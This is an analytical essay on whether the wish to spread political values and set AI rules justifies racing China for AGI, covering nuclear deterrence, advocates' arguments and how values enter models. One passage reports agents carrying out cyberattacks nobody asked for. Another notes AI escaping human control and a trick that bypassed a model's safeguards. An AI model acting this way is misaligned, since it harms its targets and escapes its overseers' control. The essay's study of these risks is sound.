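# Shaping the values and rules of advanced AI as a reason to race for AGI

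## What is left to win if nuclear deterrence survives AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The United States and China lead AI development, and many American politicians and executives want their country to reach AGI first, mostly for military and economic reasons. Another reason is that the first country to build AGI might spread its political and moral preferences through the systems that other people use, and might write the international rules for those systems. Some expect this influence to last, perhaps through value lock-in, an event after which powerful actors are very unlikely to adopt values outside a much narrower set than before. The value of this influence depends first on how AGI would affect the balance between nuclear powers, because a country that could conquer all the others would hardly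 need it.

AGI has no settled definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection in which each contributor used their own definition, because the editors had not asked for a common one. One contributor, Karl Mueller, reserves the term for a system that can also improve itself without human help. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that at least equals the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. The difference matters because self-improvement could lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. AI systems would help to build better AI systems, which would in turn help to build even better ones.

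As of December 2026, the strongest public models succeed about half the time on well-defined tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic, an AI company, was about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect that in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones.

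Racing means putting speed ahead of caution in order to reach AGI before a rival. Countries also compete to sell AI or adopt it faster, but that isn't racing in this sense. The usual fear behind racing is that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that a lead of only months could be enough and that the resulting military advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

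### Military limits on the winner

Nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear force would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. When two states both have this capability, they are in mutual nuclear vulnerability, meaning each can destroy the other even after being struck first. The number of warheads matters much less than their chance of surviving. The United States spreads its weapons across silos, bombers and submarines, Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China also move missiles around by truck.

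Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the race for AGI will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. They grant that a country that alone had AGI could set millions of artificial scientists to work on hypersonic missiles, drones and cyberattacks, and might then beat any other country in a conventional war. It might even attack early, before its rivals caught up. But a rival that could still answer with nuclear weapons would be too dangerous to invade. If AGI does break deterrence, the danger is grave whoever wins, because countries afraid of losing their deterrent will take desperate measures to keep it. These countries might give more people the authority to launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order.

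Even if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, it protects only what a state could credibly threaten nuclear war over. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, since the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a Russian counterstrike. The side with the stronger conventional forces generally wins such wars, so an AGI superpower could pick proxy wars and win them. Goldstein and Salib expect that if the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police distant regions. They doubt, for instance, that it could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

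An AGI power could therefore still have military leverage even if nuclear deterrence rules out military victory. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and an AGI power could press them in ways it could not press Russia or the United States. Some of that pressure could help it win the non-military prize. A government that depends on an AGI power for its defence may well find it prudent to buy that power's AI systems and support its proposed international standards.

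### Why Fearon expects deterrence to hold

The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest case that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, so that his argument still applies if the technology advances further than expected. He argues that a state would need either a first strike that eliminated its rival's whole arsenal or a near-perfect defence against retaliation to escape mutual vulnerability.

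A disarming strike would have to neutralize submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. AGI might vastly improve sensors and analysis, but thousands of separate pieces of hardware and software would still have to work the first time, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds of success. It would lack information, which more intelligence does not supply. The defender can also multiply decoys and move forces at random. If the oceans ever became transparent to sensors, the great powers could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

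A cyberattack on the rival's command system would disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the other side recovered. States can also make such an attack harder by isolating their command systems from outside networks more rigorously than they do now.

Defence looks even harder. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably and travel among decoys. A state could also deliver bombs without missiles, by smuggling small devices into an enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, or by releasing underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

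Fearon uses North Korea to show how little a state needs to deter a much stronger one. It has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy by comparison, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not noticeably helped the United States make it give them up. Fearon writes that contests between major powers resembled wrestling matches before nuclear weapons, and the stronger and more skilful side won. Contests between nuclear powers resemble auctions in which states bid by accepting a risk of nuclear war, and the state that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent. Winter-Levy made the same point on 80,000 Hours, saying that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's but that American leverage ends where Russia's leaders see a vital interest. Even spectacular economic growth from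 AGI would be subject to the same limit.

AGI would still matter militarily. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it to take Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks that the first users of AGI on the battlefield might likewise seize territory that a nuclear rival does not consider vital. He guesses that once both sides have AGI, defence will benefit more, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves. He also concedes that any improvement in the odds of a first strike could set off a costly and dangerous arms race. Fear of such an improvement may be enough to start one. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, which found that Chinese military researchers worry that American AI could help to find and strike China's missiles. Arms control now does less to restrain such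 a race, because New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

Others disagree with Fearon's conclusion. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s a large AI lead could make the systems needed for a disarming strike cheap enough to build, while a lagging rival could not afford to keep up.

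From here on, we assume that nuclear deterrence survives AGI. If one country could disarm all the others, it could impose its values by force, and there would be little left to say about how values spread. While deterrence holds, anyone who wants to race for the sake of values has to explain how building AGI first would shape the choices of countries that nobody can conquer.

### Three ways in which competition could decide AI's values

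*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) offers three explanations. Drexel is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. He has doubts about relying on speed even though he wants American values to prevail over Chinese ones.

He calls the most popular model breakaway dominance. In it, one country masters AI so far ahead of the others that it gains economic, cultural and political power at once, and its values spread with that power. The standard precedent is Britain, whose law, language and institutions spread across the globe during and after the industrial revolution. A government that believes in this model hardly needs a policy on values, because it only has to move faster than its rival.

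Of the three models, this one depends most on lasting, overwhelming superiority. If the rival catches up within a year or two, the leader's values may not have taken hold anywhere. Drexel thinks neither side is likely to gain a lasting lead, because Chinese labs tend to trail American ones by only months and spend a fraction as much. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and the gap narrowed while the United States tightened chip export controls. For comparison, America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. But Drexel wrote in June 2026, before METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving, and AI that accelerates AI research could still widen the leader's advantage.

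Even then, deterrence would limit what the leader could do with its lead. British institutions spread largely through an empire, over peoples who could not keep the British out, but China and the United States can keep each other out. Breakaway dominance between them would be limited to the pull of wealth and prestige and whatever pressure the leader can put on weaker states. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly argues more generally that building AGI does not automatically lead to geopolitical dominance.

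AI products can also spread encoded values, the political or moral preferences that show in a system's answers, refusals and actions. Drexel's older examples of technology that carried values are Roman aqueducts, which supplied public fountains before private homes, and the internet, whose designers favoured open protocols and disliked central control. AI's builders can encode values much more directly. Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". In the United States, the clearest effort Drexel finds is the company Anthropic's "constitutional AI", and he considers much of the rest superficial.

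Encoded values can spread even if no power can defeat another. They need users, and users care about price and availability as well as capability. Drexel considers an American triumph less probable than a world full of cheap authoritarian AI that outcompetes slightly more sophisticated American systems. In that world, the country with the second-best models would have won. His internet example is also a reason not to put too much faith in being first. American engineers built the network on libertarian principles, but China turned its own part of it into a tool for surveillance and censorship.

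In the last model, which is diplomatic, rivals gradually build shared rules and institutions to govern a dangerous technology. Drexel calls these shared control regimes "emergent" because nobody can plan them in full. The United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies but still arrived at the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency and agreements on nuclear testing, because both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. In Drexel's view, the advantage goes to the power that drafts workable controls and attaches its name to them. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech helped lead to the agency's creation, presented the United States as the responsible superpower, and drew the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors for other countries.

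By 1953 the American nuclear monopoly had been over for four years, so this success did not depend on it. A shared regime may even require that neither side be supreme, since a state able to dictate terms has little reason to bargain. A state still needs some capability to negotiate, because without advanced AI it has no restraint to offer in exchange for anyone else's, but a close second has nearly as much to offer as the leader.

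The models can also work together. Drexel expects a power whose values are already built into widely used systems to have a privileged position when countries negotiate controls. Reaching AGI first could help with both, provided that the leader built products that foreigners chose to adopt or negotiated terms that a nuclear-armed rival was willing to sign.

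## The argument for being first to shape values and rules

Few people who want their country to build AGI first make a separate argument about values. They usually combine it with military and commercial arguments, which makes it hard to tell how much would remain if nuclear deterrence held. Between them, their essays, company papers and government plans rely on six premises:

1. Some country will build AGI first, even if others hold back.
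2. The first builder's AI systems, or the rules it prefers, will spread to other countries.
3. Those systems and rules will carry the builder's political values.
4. The effect will last.
5. The values of the country that wants to race are better than its rival's.
6. Racing raises that country's chance of being first by enough to justify the risks.

The argument depends on all six premises. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be only about one in four. This calculation is a little unfair to the argument, because most of the premises can be partly true. An AI system might carry some of its builder's values to some countries for a few decades, which could still be worth something. But strong evidence for one premise can't make up for the failure of another. Someone who is certain that democracy is better than dictatorship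 still has to explain why AI built in a democracy would make other countries more democratic.

Military superiority matters mostly for how values spread and how long they last. A country could spread its AI systems by force or by selling them, and it could stay influential by suppressing rivals or because users saw no reason to switch. Advocates differ a lot in which of these they have in mind.

### How the argument reached Washington

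American worries about an AI race with China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology companies soon found the rivalry useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors used the rivalry to ask for more military spending on AI. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended a fivefold increase in that spending and tighter export controls. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022.

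After ChatGPT came out a month later, members of the administration became more worried about AGI in particular. Many in Washington came to believe that it would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz says he thinks this version of the case for racing became prominent only in 2024. He attributes this mostly to two essays, one by Leopold Aschenbrenner and one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. A commission that advises Congress on China then recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

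The Trump administration changed what winning meant. Some of its officials doubt that AGI is near, and its adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea a distraction. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said that winning meant a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, the plan is to achieve dominance through wide adoption of American products, with fewer regulations and faster construction at home.

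This version doesn't depend on military superiority. It doesn't even depend on AGI, since a country can sell the most popular AI without being the first to build the most advanced. So it is a much better argument for efforts to export AI than for racing.

OpenAI had lobbied for a similar plan. In its submission to the government, it said that the right policies would help American AI "built on democratic principles" prevail over autocratic Chinese AI. It mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. Companies can profit from an argument that is also true, but this one has spread in Washington partly because it is so useful to the people making it, so its popularity there is weak evidence that its premises hold.

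### What Aschenbrenner would do with a lead

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argues that "the free world must prevail", and he relies on military superiority more than any other advocate. His analogy is the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of military research in a few years. He expects such a lead to defeat nuclear deterrence too.

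His worry about values is mainly about dictators. Past dictatorships have always been vulnerable to coups and revolts because they needed people to enforce their orders. A robotic police force would never rebel, and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty, so a ruler with superintelligence might stay in power indefinitely.

Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know which values are right, and because he trusts experimentation, competition and the correction of errors. This makes the fifth premise easier to defend, since he only has to show that free societies are better at noticing their mistakes. It also makes any winner's power a problem for him, and he admits that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition.

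A dictator could use AGI to lock in power at home without conquering anyone or being first to build it. If nuclear deterrence holds, the Chinese government could build AGI a year or two after the United States and use it to make its rule permanent, and the United States could do little about it. An American victory would then protect Americans and perhaps some other countries, but it would not prevent the lock-in that Aschenbrenner describes.

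He wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. He compares this to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he says ultimately depended on American military power. He expects China to agree because it would know it had lost. But with its deterrent intact, China could refuse and keep building, and the United States would then have to make the benefits attractive enough to change its mind.

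### Amodei's stick and carrot

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a more detailed plan, an "entente strategy", which Mateusz quotes at length. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would then use AI to build "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot would be a share of AI's benefits for every country that supported the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too would rather accept the offer than "fight a superior foe".

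In a nuclear stalemate, China and Russia would have little reason to fear the stick, so only the carrot would clearly still work. But the carrot depends on the coalition having something that others can't get elsewhere. A rival a few months behind could make a similar offer without asking anyone to become more democratic.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, puts more weight on influence that doesn't require force. It describes a continuing contest to shape the "values, rules, and norms" of a world with advanced AI, which Anthropic thinks the word "race" obscures by wrongly suggesting a finish line. Countries compete to build the most capable models, use them at home, supply them to the rest of the world and remain politically stable through the resulting economic upheaval. Anthropic considers capability the most important of these, partly because people prefer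 better models. But it concedes that China could make up for less capable models by adopting AI faster and selling cheap, subsidized systems abroad.

The paper's central claim is that the rules and norms for AI will reflect the political system of whichever country builds the most advanced models. Anthropic gives two reasons why this matters. China already uses AI for censorship and surveillance and exports the tools to other autocrats, and it could do more of both if it took the lead. A lead for democracies would also help them negotiate "favorable terms" with authoritarian states.

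A country can export surveillance tools without military superiority if it has willing buyers. It might need some military superiority to get favourable terms, depending on the terms. Neither reason shows that foreign users of an American model would come to hold more liberal views, or that governments would copy the leader's rules. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes the company more sharply, comparing its certainty to religious dogma and accusing it of ignoring contrary evidence.

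### Staying ahead while slowing down

Amodei's more recent essays make his position harder to classify. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it was deeply unclear whether its political systems, including democracies, were mature enough to wield it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

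Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much time as they are ahead of China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them, according to the summary in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He fears that these projects would take less care over alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers or users intend. Even if they avoided disaster, he writes, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. This part of his case depends on military superiority, so it is much weaker if deterrence holds.

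Bauschard agrees that democracies can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what they would be leading in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problems while China has AI in more factories, phones and government offices. The AI in phones and offices may well matter more for spreading values. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but treats the same systems as obedient instruments of the state when he writes about China. An AI system outside human control wouldn't reliably promote anyone's political values.

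In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wrote that AI companies should slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed a training run. Amodei rejects both a full pause and a rush to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. So he wants democracies to be first without putting speed ahead of caution. That is consistent if democracies are far enough ahead or can slow China down by other means.

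### Is there a Chinese version?

The closest match to the American argument in recent Chinese writing is a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The post spread widely in September 2026, and Zhang (2026) translates it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu thinks that AI could lead either to communism, with much higher living standards, or to a world like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. He asks readers to guess which would follow if Anthropic controlled the world's most advanced AI forever.

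Like Aschenbrenner, Liu believes that whoever controls the most advanced AI will shape society, and he distrusts the other side's values. He also holds a version of the first premise, since he expects AI to take over the work he is good at but sees no point in stopping, because other companies would build the same thing anyway. But he fears private companies rather than a foreign government. He wants everyone to have cheap and open access to the best AI, and doesn't ask for a permanent Chinese lead. Cheap Chinese models could still spread Chinese values abroad, whether or not Liu wants them to.

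Chinese state media have answered the American argument more directly. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article from the state-run Global Times, attributes Amodei's remarks on China to commercial interests and quotes an expert who called them "hostile" and "groundless". It leaves open whether China should try to shape the world's AI itself.

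China's published plans are mostly about the economy. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI, and that the five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The country's economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals within about five years. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all said they want to build AGI.

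Economic plans are weak evidence about what Chinese leaders would do with AGI, because governments don't publish all their ambitions. They still count against the common claim that China is already racing for AGI and will continue whatever the United States does. But American policy could make that claim come true. The researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant there said the Action Plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules.

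### From a lead to lasting influence

When people debate whether to race, they usually take several other claims for granted. Mateusz separates four theses about "DSA-AI", his name for AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage:

- The theoretical thesis is that such AI is possible.
- The beneficial hegemony thesis is that it would be good, other things being equal, for the United States to gain this advantage first.
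- The practical thesis is that the United States can build such AI in present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment.
- The race thesis is that trying to build it is America's best bet for making its values dominate the future, even if its rivals react by racing too or by attacking.

The race thesis can be false even if the other three are true. The United States might end an arms race further ahead of China but worse off than when it started, if both countries had become less safe during the race.

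Mateusz doubts the practical thesis. American superiority did not bring success in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq, and all of these opponents were far weaker than China. His extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age tools and attack visitors. Modern states could easily kill them, but no state has found an acceptable way to make them join the modern world. He grants that nobody has much to gain from trying, but the example still shows that destroying people is much easier than changing how they live, which is what spreading values requires.

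If nuclear deterrence holds, the practical thesis is false, and the most that the United States can win is a smaller advantage. Mateusz complains that advocates of racing rarely say what they would do with that advantage, and he considers some options. The United States could strike China before it caught up, but it didn't strike Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, when it was in a similar position. It could sabotage Chinese AI projects with cyberattacks. But Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare, and China has more and better-trained engineers than Iran and strong reasons to protect its AI projects. The lead also might not last long. He concludes that if the United States isn't willing to use its advantage, there is no point in racing for it.

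This objection is strong against Aschenbrenner, who expects China to give in once it sees that it has lost, but weaker against people who hope to spread values without force. Mateusz assumes that the advocates all want a decisive strategic advantage, whatever they call it, although Amodei says a temporary advantage might be enough. Most of the options Mateusz considers are also attacks of some kind. He quotes Amodei's offer of shared benefits, but his main reply is that China would soon catch up.

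A leader that couldn't coerce China might still sell its AI to most of the world, or use its reputation to get its preferred safety standards adopted. But it would have to persuade buyers and other governments before China caught up, and they would have to stick with their choices after its lead ended. Anthropic's paper covers how to win customers more fully than how the leader would keep its influence once those customers had alternatives.

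### Would a democratic first builder be a safe one?

Some advocates argue that democracies have to build AGI first because they would build it safely and give it good values. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the race-to-safe-first thesis. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, considers it one of the most sophisticated reasons for what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments abandon safety rules to outrun a rival. He attributes the idea of a "values contest" to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but in the line he cites from Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, Altman said only that it was essential to develop AI "with democratic values in mind".

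Abiri objects that being first wouldn't keep AGI in democratic hands, because other governments might steal or copy it and then remove the safeguards and values its makers had put in. He concludes that in a race without safety rules, the least scrupulous users would end up with the technology anyway. His best example is LLaMA, a model from the American company Meta that leaked onto file-sharing networks in March 2023. He also cites research showing that users could cheaply remove the safety training from its successor, Llama 2. He mentions later leaks of "Llama-3" and "Orca-2025", but the news report he cites is about the 2023 leak.

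Aschenbrenner also fears theft. He thinks security at American AI companies is so poor that China could easily steal the key algorithms or an entire model, and he wants the companies to secure their work before they get any closer to AGI. Better security would answer part of Abiri's objection. So would a shortage of chips, because a thief needs many of them to run a stolen model for millions of users. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. Neither better security nor a chip shortage helps with models that developers publish for anyone to download and retrain.

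Abiri also doubts that a lead would last long enough to matter. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. And he argues that if the first AGI were badly misaligned, nobody could recall or repair it, so its builder's good intentions would make no difference.

The best reply to Abiri is that a large lead gives the leader time to be careful, even though being first isn't safe in itself. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes this argument well. The leader might need to stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were safe. It could do so with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead it would probably press on. Anthropic adds that when rivals are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them.

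Anthropic also argues that China would be a less careful leader. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any results of safety tests. An American government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The difference is real, but it comes from one trick and a model released in 2025, and Anthropic competes with the companies it criticizes. The test is also better evidence of how easily criminals could misuse the models than of which country would keep control of a superintelligence.

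If the reply succeeds, it shows that a large lead is valuable, but not that racing is a good way to get one. Anthropic itself estimates that American models are "at least several months" ahead, which is much closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years. If both countries respond to a narrow gap by cutting corners, neither gains the time that was supposed to make the winner safe. Anthropic hopes to extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months, mainly by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Those measures would slow China down without making American companies less careful.

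Caution may also shrink the leader's advantage less than advocates of racing assume. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one, and estimates that concrete safety demands would change the race by "maybe 1-2%". A long pause by the United States alone would shrink its lead more, but most people who want a pause want China to join it. If the estimate is roughly right, American companies could accept these demands and still reach AGI first.

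## How political values enter an AI model and how they can be changed

The argument for racing depends on AI systems carrying the political values of the country that builds them. Developers can influence a model's politics at several stages, from the text it is trained on to the filters that check its answers before users see them. The question "Is Taiwan a country?" can illustrate these stages. Taiwan has had its own government since 1949, and today it has elections, an army and a currency. China claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Most other governments deal with Taiwan without formally recognizing it as a state.

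### Training text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. It can pick up a position on Taiwan at this stage without anyone choosing one. If most Chinese-language documents about the island call it an inseparable part of China, the model will learn to continue Chinese sentences that way. Text with no obvious political purpose can have the same effect. For example, the international standard for country codes lists Taiwan as a province of China, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) names the standard as one possible cause of pro-Beijing answers.

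A government that controls its own country's media can influence models built elsewhere. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for passages from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or had distributed through an official app. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking official sites would leave most of them in place. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, but their models could complete between 3 and 10 percent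 of the phrases most typical of Chinese state media, so those phrases were probably in the training text.

State media can make up a much larger share of a model's training data in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts state media's share of web data as high as 17.8 percent for Uyghur. Some propagandists may already be writing to influence models rather than people. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), Russia's Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data. TildeOpen's developers filter Russian state propaganda out of their training text. Other developers could do the same with Chinese articles about Taiwan, but someone would have to decide which claims count as propaganda.

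### Feedback and written principles

After this first stage, developers train the model to give the kind of answers they want. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a separate scoring model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well. The model will learn to describe both governments' claims to Taiwan if the raters prefer that, or to give Beijing's position if their guidelines call for it.

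Developers can also have an AI model rate answers by comparing them with written principles. Anthropic calls its principles a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, it tells its Claude models to offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not share their opinions on divisive issues. In its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly asks its models to take an objective point of view and describe the main positions fairly.

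Under either document, a model would probably answer that Taiwan governs itself, that China claims it and that few states recognize it. This sounds neutral to most people in a liberal society, but the Chinese government doesn't consider the matter open to debate, so it considers even a balanced answer wrong. Anthropic's constitution also requires Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, a rule few dictators would want in the models they use.

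### Operator instructions and filters

Many people use AI through a product from a company other than the model's developer. This company, the operator, adds instructions that users usually don't see. An operator can tell the model how to refer to Taiwan, within limits set by the developer. Far less explicit instructions can also change the model's answers. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) told models only that they were running inside a company in a particular country. Some gave answers more favourable to China when told the company was in mainland China than when told it was in the United States.

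The provider can also run separate software that blocks or replaces answers. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese-language media, asked the Chinese model Z.ai about Taiwan, and its answer only repeated the official line that the island has been part of China "since ancient times". When a conversation about schools that collapsed in the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake turned to the activist Ai Weiwei, the model stopped altogether. A sudden stop like this suggests a filter, but outsiders can't always tell the effects of filters from those of training. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's written reasoning sometimes contained material that its final answer left out, especially when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or encouraged people to mobilize.

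The difference between training and filters matters for open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so others can run and retrain them. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers avoids the provider's filter but keeps whatever training put into the parameters. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than an otherwise identical one about a foreign or fictional place. Open-weight models showed the same gap, which suggests that at least part of the restriction comes from training, although the experiments could not fully separate the effects of training and filters.

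### Legal demands in China and the United States

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites separatism, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. A company therefore can't safely offer the Chinese public a chatbot that calls Taiwan a country.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe how the Chinese government enforces political restrictions on AI models. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release, and 238 services completed the registration in 2024. Companies must also ensure their training data is lawful and retrain models that produce illegal content. Between April and July 2025, the internet regulator ran a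 campaign that made companies tighten their models' political restrictions. BaiChuan, for example, stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved their software for blocking sensitive content. In August 2026, IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* summarized an article about these measures.

A model can't pass the Chinese assessment simply by refusing to discuss politics. Under the technical standard issued in 2024, it must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. Companies therefore have a reason to train their models to give an approved answer about Taiwan.

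The American rules are much narrower. President Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers only language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the order's main example of a forbidden ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Vendors can show compliance largely through documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and by giving users a way to report biased answers.

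The order doesn't mention Taiwan or restrict what companies sell to other customers. But if a company doesn't want to maintain two versions of a model, the government's preferences could affect everyone who uses it. The order also makes it harder to say which American values an American AGI would have, because the next president could define "neutral" differently.

### How models from different countries compare

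Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) made one of the broadest comparisons of models' political values in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. In late 2024, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without asking for an opinion. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positively its own description portrayed the person. The researchers had labelled each figure with the causes they supported or opposed, which showed which causes each model favoured.

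Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Chinese models were especially critical of opponents of China's government. Models were also more favourable towards China when they answered in Chinese. Buyl and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of country and language, because a Russian model, for instance, usually learns from more Russian text than other models do.

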